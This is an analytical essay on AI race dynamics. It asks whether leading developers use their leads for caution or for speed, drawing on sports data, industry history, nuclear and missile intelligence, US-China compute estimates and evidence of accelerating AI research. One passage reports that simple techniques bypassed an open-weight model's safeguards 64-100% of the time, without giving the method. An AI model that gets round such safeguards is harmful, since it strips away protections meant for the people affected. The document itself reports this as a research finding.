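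The distance to other competitors also mattered. Athletes with a close rival just ahead and a wide gap behind attempted 1.2 kg more than athletes with close rivals on both sides. Those with a close rival just behind and a wide gap ahead attempted 1.2 kg less. A close pursuer therefore made lifters more careful, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it makes the leader cut safety. The results differ because an easier lift helps an athlete protect a lead, while precautions slow an AI developer down.

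Weightlifters in the lead chose safer weights but were also more likely to fail at any given weight. The chance of success was at least 10% higher in sixth place than in first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute mainly to pressure at the top. If they had recorded only failed lifts, they might have concluded that leaders were reckless. Outsiders who judge AI companies by their releases could likewise mistake the effects of pressure for recklessness.

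Other sports data don't show the same pattern. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* examined professional teams in two-stage contests and found no support for the theory that trailing teams take more risks at the end, or for the theory that an early win makes the leading team try harder.

### Disk drives

The hard disk drive industry is a closer parallel to AI because its companies competed to improve the same technology. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Lerner found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, as a theory by Reinganum had predicted. The pattern was weaker when firms made drives for their own use or when many new firms were entering the market.

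*Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why a leader might innovate less. The disk drive maker with the densest storage could take customers from its competitors. A leader that improved its drive further mostly kept customers it already had, while a follower that overtook it could win customers from everyone. Igami (2013) studied a related effect using data on drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established firms adopted new products later than new entrants did, and Igami estimated that their reluctance to replace their own products explained at least 51% of the delay.

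This evidence is about speed rather than caution. A drive maker that delayed a new product to protect sales of the old one did not necessarily spend the extra time on testing. The same incentive could still give an AI leader time for caution, because its next model also replaces its current one. But leading AI developers have usually trained and released the next model anyway, so the incentive to wait is either weak in AI or outweighed by other pressures.

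Thompson and Kuhn (2017) found that winning a race to patent an idea led firms to do more follow-on innovation, and that the winners' later research was closer to what the patent covered. They identified cases in which firms raced to patent the same idea, then used a cut-off between winning and losing to estimate the effect of winning. This result doesn't directly contradict Lerner's, because a patent gives a firm legal protection that being ahead doesn't, but it does show that a firm in front may have good reasons to keep going.

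The size of the lead may explain some of the disagreement. *Is AI like disk drives* tentatively concludes, as do some of the patent-race models, that followers give up when the gap is large. The leader would then have the time and money to make its systems safer. Nobody has established how large the gap would need to be in AI.

### How far these contests resemble AI development

Fund managers, like weightlifters, can protect a lead by being cautious. If they sell risky shares, they are less likely to lose their position through bad luck. But an AI developer loses part of its lead by being cautious. So even if leading athletes and fund managers are reliably careful, we shouldn't expect leading AI companies to be careful too.

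The laboratory race is more realistic in this respect, because a player who chose Safe lost half a step to an opponent who chose Unsafe. But its rules gave leaders an extra reason to be careful, because only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. A leader therefore had about 100 points to lose, while a player who was sure to finish behind could keep playing Unsafe at no risk. The hazard in AI development is shared, so a leading developer has less reason for caution than the leader in the experiment had. On the other hand, people may take more care when their choices could hurt others, which the experiment couldn't test because its risks were purely private.

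As in *Racing to the Precipice*, a narrow win earned the same prize as a wide one, so a leader who was sure of winning gained little by extending its lead.

The participants weren't companies, either. They spent about 20 minutes on the study for a bonus of at most £5. They had no investors expecting growth, no customers who might leave and no staff whose pay depended on a launch. If leaders do become more careful without such pressures, the pressures could explain why AI companies often don't. Fund managers do have customers who reward the best results, and research findings are mixed on whether managers of leading funds reduce risk.

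Participants also knew exactly how far ahead or behind they were, which real developers don't. The screen showed both players' positions and accumulated risk after every round, so a leader could see whether they were far enough ahead to play Safe.

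## Do developers overestimate how close their rivals are?

Developers have to estimate their lead. If they habitually overestimate how close their rivals are, they will hurry when they have time to spare, and better information should slow them down. Governments made this mistake at least twice with nuclear weapons, but the evidence that AI companies make it is much weaker.

### How a leader could get it wrong

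A developer sees only the models its rival has released and has to guess how far the rival has come since. Secrecy makes the guess unreliable, but it doesn't by itself make the rival look closer than it is.

A leader may rush even when it thinks its rival is probably far behind, because underestimating the rival and losing the race could be worse for it than overestimating the rival and hurrying unnecessarily. Suppose being overtaken would be ten times as bad for a company as the extra risk it runs by skipping some safety work. Skipping the work would then be in the company's interest whenever it sees more than a 10% chance that the rival is close enough to overtake it. If two-thirds of the harm from its haste would fall on others and the company ignores that share, the threshold drops to about 3%.

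A company may correctly believe that its rival is probably far behind and still hurry in case the rival is close. A better estimate won't slow such a company down unless the company is nearly certain of it.

People who report on rivals also tend to benefit if those rivals seem close. A research manager who wants more chips has a better case if a competitor is close, and so does an executive who wants lighter regulation. This can distort a leader's view even if nobody lies. If three analysts honestly estimate a lead at 3, 6 and 12 months, the people asking for money will quote the 3-month estimate.

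### The German bomb

The Allies had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the German government began a formal uranium research programme in April 1939. Leading scientists warned President Roosevelt that Germany might have a head start of up to two years (Quinn, 2014, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*).

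By the end of 1942, however, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never built an industrial programme like the American-led Manhattan Project. The Allies had only fragments of intelligence about this. Preston (2017), in a history paper at Columbia University, attributes the scale of the Allied effort to uncertainty combined with fear of the worst case.

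In 1943 the US Army created the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing armies through Europe to find out how far Germany had got toward an atomic bomb. In November 1944 they found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. The Allies had therefore overestimated their rival for about two years, and the people in charge learned this eight months before the first American bomb test.

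Work on the bomb did not slow down. CERN Courier describes a rush to assemble the bombs at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, where few people questioned whether to continue even though Germany was close to defeat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left on Christmas Eve 1944 because he had joined only to deter a German bomb. A contributor to the New York Review of Books knew of no other scientist who left over the Alsos findings.

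In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat later explained why others stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some colleagues thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Security officials also forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, which must have made the news less likely to spread.

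The project had also acquired new purposes. Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, its director, saying in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, describes a gradual shift from deterring Germany to using the bomb first, against Japan. Fear of Germany explains why the Allies started so hurriedly, but it cannot explain the last eight months. In the documentary *The Day after Trinity*, the physicist Frank Oppenheimer said it would have been good to stop a little sooner, maybe after Germany's surrender.

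American officials later made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. Houghton writes in a University of Maryland dissertation that they expected a Soviet atomic bomb in 1953 at the earliest. It came in 1949.

### The missile gap

By the late 1950s American officials were overestimating the Soviet Union instead. In October 1957 the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. US intelligence agencies judged in August 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles around 1960 and perhaps 500 one or two years later. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

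American estimates of Soviet missile numbers tended to match the interests of the people making them. The Air Force, which would operate America's own intercontinental missiles, usually gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower ones.

American satellites began returning film of Soviet territory in August 1960. After studying the photographs, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers. Historians now generally put the true number at four. The United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles by the end of that year, so it was ahead of the Soviet Union.

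In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles, but the American build-up continued. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for money to build missile submarines faster and to double the production capacity for Minuteman, a new land-based missile. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles.

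McNamara said that year that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Part of the uncertainty he blamed was about the future. Satellites could count existing missiles but could not show how many the Soviet Union would build next, so Washington prepared for a large number. By then, factories, contracts and military commands also depended on the programme.

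These cases support the claim that leaders overestimate secretive rivals. But in both, the leader kept going after learning the truth, so correcting the overestimate may not make a leader more cautious.

### What AI leaders have believed

AI executives seldom quantify a rival's progress in public, and the few recorded judgements err in both directions. In December 2018 Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had left its board that year, told the company's leaders by email that the probability of OpenAI staying relevant against Google and its laboratory DeepMind was zero without a dramatic change in execution and resources. By the time OpenAI published the email in 2024, it had released ChatGPT, and Google had spent more than a year trying to catch up.

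Musk may not have overestimated a rival here, though it looks that way, because he had attached a condition. OpenAI arguably got the change in resources he had asked for when it received $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and far more later.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, underestimated how close China was. He said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead in AI, but by the end of the year he was saying that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months.

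The best-known surprise came on January 20, 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost less than $6 million. On January 27, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

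Investors had underestimated DeepSeek, but it is less clear that rival developers had. In an essay that month on DeepSeek and export controls, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older, at a cost roughly in line with the existing trend. If he had expected this, Anthropic hadn't underestimated DeepSeek by much. But he was writing after the release and defending restrictions on chip exports that R1 seemed to have made pointless. A forecast from a few months earlier would be much better evidence.

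The $6 million figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips, so anyone who took it as the full cost of R1 would have thought DeepSeek was far more efficient than it was.

Altman called R1 impressive for its price and announced that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". His response is unusually direct evidence that news of a close rival makes a leading developer want to go faster. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI then did so. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on January 31, but had already promised it for around that time.

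DeepSeek's R1 doesn't fit well with the theory that developers rush because they overestimate their rivals. People who had thought China was years behind learned that it wasn't, and this increased the pressure for speed. The shock may also have made people more likely to overestimate China later. The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb, which came earlier than expected, may have had the same effect on the US officials who later expected hundreds of Soviet missiles.

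### How far behind is China?

Outsiders can check one part of a rival's position, its computing power, much as satellite images were once used to count missiles. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centres, which the chipmaker Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units outside four buildings, which indicated how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings held.

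Cottier and Bye estimated that the three buildings already operating at Horinger held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit of comparison, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have about 12%. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

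Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, each about a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300. Huawei's chips made that year would then have roughly a 25th of the total computing power of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

A leader probably doesn't have the years to spare that these figures alone suggest, because Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. ServerNews, a Russian technology site citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported in October 2026 that foreign cloud services were giving China the equivalent of 1 million H100s that year, about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. The site expects this to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

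According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Chinese developers have also stayed close by using smuggled Nvidia chips and by training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. The US government and American AI companies moved to block all of these routes in November, and Parekh now puts the American lead at about nine months, up from between three and six.

China can therefore be four years behind in making chips and less than a year behind in AI models. People can quote the smaller gap to argue that the race is close, or the larger one to argue that America has time. Counting missiles settled the argument in 1961 because both sides were worried about the missiles themselves, but counting chips can't settle it now because computing power is only one ingredient of a capable model.

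### Is China racing at all?

Some scholars think Americans have misjudged China's intentions as well as its progress. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created almost all of the narrative that China is racing for lasting dominance.

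Rendall and colleagues suspect that some people who say China is racing to develop AI believe it, while others exaggerate. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which they compare with earlier groups that had privileged information and gained from exaggerating foreign threats. The Air Force of the 1950s fits this description well. They also warn that the claim could become true, because China may feel forced to race if Americans insist that it already is.

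They acknowledge that their case relies mostly on what China says and does in public, which is poor evidence about a secret programme. The Soviet Union, for example, did not announce its atomic bomb in advance. The Chinese government's intentions may also matter little to an American developer. If Chinese companies are nine months behind, they could overtake a leader that stopped for a year, whether or not Beijing wanted a race.

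Executives who warn about China have something to gain. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" and called for continued limits on chip exports. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who dismissed the safety argument as a way to protect America's advantage, a reading that also serves the newspaper's interests. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but Amodei also asked American companies to slow down in the same essay, which makes it less likely that he was exaggerating China's progress to justify speed.

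Even a leader that knows exactly where its rivals are will rush if it overestimates the danger of coming second. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that nobody won the race for electricity, cars or computers in a way that changed the balance of power. In most technologies, being two years behind means having a slightly worse product. AI would be different if, past some threshold, it could improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months became decisive. The essay, which predates GPT-5, is sceptical about this, but it is harder to be sceptical now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

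### What secrecy hides

Developers have reason to hide how fast they are moving, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, extensive access to internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty.

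Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, wrote to the company about them. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied on December 4, declining to provide the full report but accepting that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

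A competitor knows that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, but it can't examine most of the evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the speedup is uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic would then need between four and about nine months to make what used to be a year's progress, and a rival that plans for the worst case will assume four.

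Secrecy seems to have led outsiders to underestimate Anthropic before this, though. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, it considered a figure above 2 plausible.

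Even full access does not remove the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but suggests the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a company and its evaluators can disagree about this with the same data, a competitor without that data has little chance of judging it well.

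Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a rival that learned how Anthropic had sped up could copy the method. But some facts, such as the date an internal model reached a given score on a common test, would help rivals judge a company's position without helping them much to catch up. Companies could disclose such facts while keeping their methods secret, although a company that was comfortably ahead might not want its investors or staff to hear that it had time to wait.

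### Right about rivals and racing anyway

Leaders may choose speed even when they judge correctly that several rivals are close behind. An American developer's nearest rivals are mostly other American companies. These companies release models every few months and hire one another's staff, so a leader that badly misjudged a rival's progress should soon find out.

In some formal models, a leader that knows its exact position still races. Confidence about being ahead doesn't guarantee caution in practice either. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying that the United States is "leading China, and all others", but he has played down calls for a slowdown.

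Misjudging rivals probably explains some sudden bursts of speed better than it explains the general habit of spending leads on speed. A surprise such as R1 can make a company bring a launch forward, and an exaggerated threat can help it win resources or lighter rules. But nobody has shown that leading AI developers consistently overestimate how close their rivals are, and the recorded mistakes include at least as many underestimates as overestimates.

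### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence would be forecasts that developers wrote down in advance. At fixed dates, each company could record when it expected particular rivals to reach a given score on a common test. It would need to give both its median estimate, the date it thought as likely to be too early as too late, and the worst case it was planning for. Outside evaluators with access to several companies could later establish when each rival's internal models reached that score.

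Developers would be overestimating their rivals if their median forecasts of when rivals will catch up were usually too early. If those forecasts were accurate but developers set launch schedules by the earliest plausible date, the cause would be that underestimating a rival hurts them more than overestimating one. Telling these explanations apart would take more than a handful of forecasts, because one unexpected breakthrough could make a whole group of them look too late.

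Researchers would also need to see what companies did after learning that a lead was longer than they had thought. Internal schedules would show whether they added testing time or started the next training run. Anthropic could provide one test, because it has made a conditional promise to delay that requires clear evidence about competitors. Evaluators working inside several companies could supply that evidence, and the date of Anthropic's next training run would then show how much it mattered.

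## How quickly does a lead in AI disappear?

A developer that judges its rivals correctly may still have little time to spare. Since early 2025, other leading companies have matched the best public model within about two weeks to three and a half months, and makers of freely downloadable models have needed roughly four to seven months. A short lead isn't enough reason for a developer to use it for speed before it disappears. The case for doing so is stronger if AI is speeding up AI research, because a developer that loses progress early would then fall further behind later.

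### Leading companies

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step. Epoch AI's scores and release dates also show how long six leading models lasted before another company matched them:

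| Leading model | Score | First match from another company | Score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | 147.3 | Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 147.4 | 84 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | 153.5 | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | 153.5 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, December 2025) | 153.7 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, December 2025) | 153.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | 155.3 | 56 days |
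| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | 155.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google, February 2026) | 156.6 | 14 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google, February 2026) | 156.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI, March 2026) | 157.7 | 14 days |

The median delay is about 40 days. The scores are imprecise (Gemini 3 Pro's uncertainty range is 151 to 161), so a difference of a fraction of a point means very little. Google may have stayed ahead after December, or it may never have been ahead.

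A leader usually stays ahead of any particular rival for longer than this. Anthropic took 79 days to match Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta took about four months to match GPT-5.2. But a leader loses first place to whichever rival is fastest, so leads tend to shorten as more companies compete.

The 2025 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, found a similar convergence in ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The gap between the top two models shrank from 4.9% in 2023 to 0.7% in 2024.

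### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through a service its developer controls. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI found the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Open-weight models lagged by four months on average.

Epoch AI's data can support a lag of four, six or seven months for open models, depending on the measure. The four-month estimate is generous to them. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the test results and recalculated the scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring a higher score outright gives a lag of six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

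Epoch AI also warns that its figure may be too low. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones.

Another analysis, *How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb, uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, matching the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long ago closed models were at GLM-5.2's level, and it doesn't predict how long Z.ai will need to reach 60.

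Catching up can take longer than headlines suggest. Fast Company Middle East described Z.ai's GLM-5 as an "Opus-like model" that appeared within a week of Anthropic's, but GLM-5 scored 146.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 155.3 for Opus 4.6. That put it slightly below OpenAI's o3, which was ten months old.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyberattack skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short security tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulated attacks are weaker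 evidence because AISI has far fewer of them. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3.

### From Mythos to GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, working attacks on software flaws without human help. AISI considered it one of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, and cautioned that it could not predict from its lag figures whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

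Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, reported on September 29 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building such exploits on its own. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, summarises Anthropic as saying that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at this. Z.ai had come close about five months after Anthropic's announcement. But Amodei says Anthropic first had models of this class in February, so its private lead was closer to seven months.

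Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying a free competitor as dangerous. But Fasano and colleagues also cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In July, CAISI had still judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

### The United States and China

Every model that has held the top score on the ECI since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Parekh's more recent estimate of nine months falls within that range.

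By contrast, the 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% and described it as largely closed, according to Caixin Global (2026). The comparison uses Arena ratings, where the top models score around 1,500, so a 2.7% difference is about 40 points. With that gap, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Chinese models could be seven months behind and still score this close, because many everyday questions are too easy to separate the best models.

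Estimates of a lead also depend on the choice of tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat the American model Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but beat Claude Fable 5, also American, on only 12. Moonshot chose the tests, so even the 12 may overstate how well K3 compares with Fable 5.

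### How a lead leaks

The research firm SemiAnalysis describes AI progress as a cycle in which one company pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. Sometimes they need to know little more than that an approach works. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning and gave few details about its training, but it published charts showing that o1 did better when it spent longer reasoning. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, just over four months later. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, but a company that knows an approach works can commit more people to it and abandon the alternatives.

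AI companies used to reveal much more in their published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a public paper in 2017. By 2023, OpenAI was withholding the size and training details of GPT-4, partly for competitive reasons. Companies have recently disclosed a little more to coordinate on safety. OpenAI published a record of its models' pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in November, and Anthropic did the same in December (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). These records probably do little to help rivals catch up.

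Staff who change jobs can't legally take confidential documents, but they take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor.

Rivals can also copy a model through distillation, by training their own on its answers. Google has complained of companies that send its models huge numbers of prompts to extract the models' patterns of reasoning, according to Fast Company Middle East. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argues that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong model and a nearly leading one. It doesn't attribute all of China's progress to distillation, since Chinese developers also have excellent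 researchers and strong models of their own.

Copying in these ways seems to be far cheaper than discovery. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Z.ai still came close to Anthropic's Mythos in one important skill within months.

Delaying a new model's release postpones distillation, because rivals cannot query a model they cannot access. Pausing training while continuing to sell the existing model still lets rivals distill that model.

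### Leaks in other industries

Technology leaked out of companies long before AI. Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) surveyed 100 American firms in 13 industries. Rivals usually learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and usually knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year. They got this knowledge from staff who changed employers, from conversations between engineers, from suppliers and customers, and by taking products apart.

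Once those firms' rivals had the information, they still had to build a product with it. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) studied 48 new products and found that, on average, imitating one took about 70% as long as the original development and cost about 65% as much. AI companies often have a working equivalent of a competitor's product in less time than the rivals in Mansfield's research needed to learn the details.

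The comparison is rough because Mansfield relied on firms' own estimates, and most AI catch-up times are measured from release, when the leader may already have had its model for months. Even so, the gap between Anthropic's first Mythos-class models and GLM-5.3 was seven months, less than a year.

### "The lead is fragile, so use it for speed"

If a developer is six months ahead of a rival that works 50% faster, its lead shrinks by half a month each month. Pausing for four months would use up the whole lead, but the lead would shrink to four months in that time even if the developer kept working.

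| | Lead after four months of work | Lead after a four-month hold | Cost of the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| Half a month leaks per month | 4 months | 0 months | 4 months |

The hold shortens the leader's six-month lead by four months, just as it would with no leak. The other two months would have leaked away anyway, but the hold seems to use up more than four because the leader ends up with no lead.

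The leak also limits how long the hold sets the developer back. With no leak, the hold would shorten the developer's lead by four months for as long as the race continued. With the leak, the developer would have lost its whole lead after 12 months even without the hold, so the hold makes no difference from then on. A developer may therefore lose little by giving up a lead that will vanish anyway.

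A hold may reduce the lead even less if the leak slows as the gap narrows and there is less left to copy. If a twelfth of the lead leaks away each month, a six-month lead initially shrinks at the same rate as before, but a four-month hold leaves it only 3.4 months shorter than it would have been without the hold.

A developer with a fragile lead has good reason to use it soon, but could use it for caution as easily as for speed. The developer must be ahead to test and secure a new capability before a less careful rival has it. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used their early access to Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 came out later, and in the researchers' tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

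Anthropic has made a more careful argument against pausing alone. According to Tom's Hardware's report on the company's essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic would slow down only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. In this view, a halt by one company would only change which company leads.

In the example above, a four-month hold achieves more than that. The rival catches up only on the last day, so nobody advances beyond the leader's current model for four months. If the rival doesn't speed up in response, the whole frontier is delayed by four months. The rival moves ahead only if the leader waits longer, and only those extra months fit Anthropic's description.

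When a lead is very short, most of a long hold comes after rivals have caught up. A one-month lead with the same leak would last only 20 days after the leader stopped. The gaps between leading companies are often about this small, so a developer has good reason to expect that it would lose first place during a four-month training hold without delaying the frontier much. But two more weeks of testing would fit within those 20 days, so the short lead doesn't explain why a developer would skip them.

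### If early progress compounds

These examples assume that a month of work produces the same progress whenever a developer does it. If better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, a developer that pauses also delays every later speedup in its research.

The best evidence that this is happening is METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

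When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

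A small experiment shows how a newer model might help a leader extend its lead. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6. This was a pilot with a single task whose success was easy to measure. And when a leader sells its newest model, competitors can buy some of the same advantage.

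To see what acceleration could do to the cost of a hold, suppose a developer's research speed multiplies by the same factor during each year of work, and stays constant while it pauses. METR's estimate compares two past periods and doesn't establish that such growth will continue. If it did, a four-month hold would set the developer back by these amounts, measured in months of progress at its starting speed:

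| Growth in speed per year of work | Cost one year after the hold begins | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 1.1 times | 4.3 months | 4.8 months |
| 1.4 times | 5.3 months | 7.4 months |
| 1.9 times | 6.8 months | 13.0 months |
| 2.8 times | 9.5 months | 26.5 months |

At 1.9 times, the developer would lose more than three times as much progress after two years as it would without acceleration, while compounding would hardly matter at 1.1 times. METR's range is therefore consistent with both a strong argument against pausing and a very weak one.

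Even if AI progress accelerates rapidly, a four-month hold doesn't necessarily shorten the lead by more than four months. If better models speed up a rival's work as much as they sped up the leader's, the rival passes through the same stages, only later. The leader does give up more of its lead in capability, because more progress now happens in each month. For the lead to grow in months, the leader would have to accelerate more than its rival does at the same stage, for instance because it can afford more computing power or keep its research methods secret.

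Public measurements don't clearly show leads growing in this way. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026, but AISI found that the lag in cyber skills had shrunk. Neither measurement includes the models that companies keep to themselves, where a growing lead would appear first.

Acceleration also makes time for caution more valuable. If a developer makes two months of progress each month, its safety staff have half as long to study each advance unless their own work speeds up equally, which it may not. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements of what AI can do. In one of the new tests, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable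 Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful.

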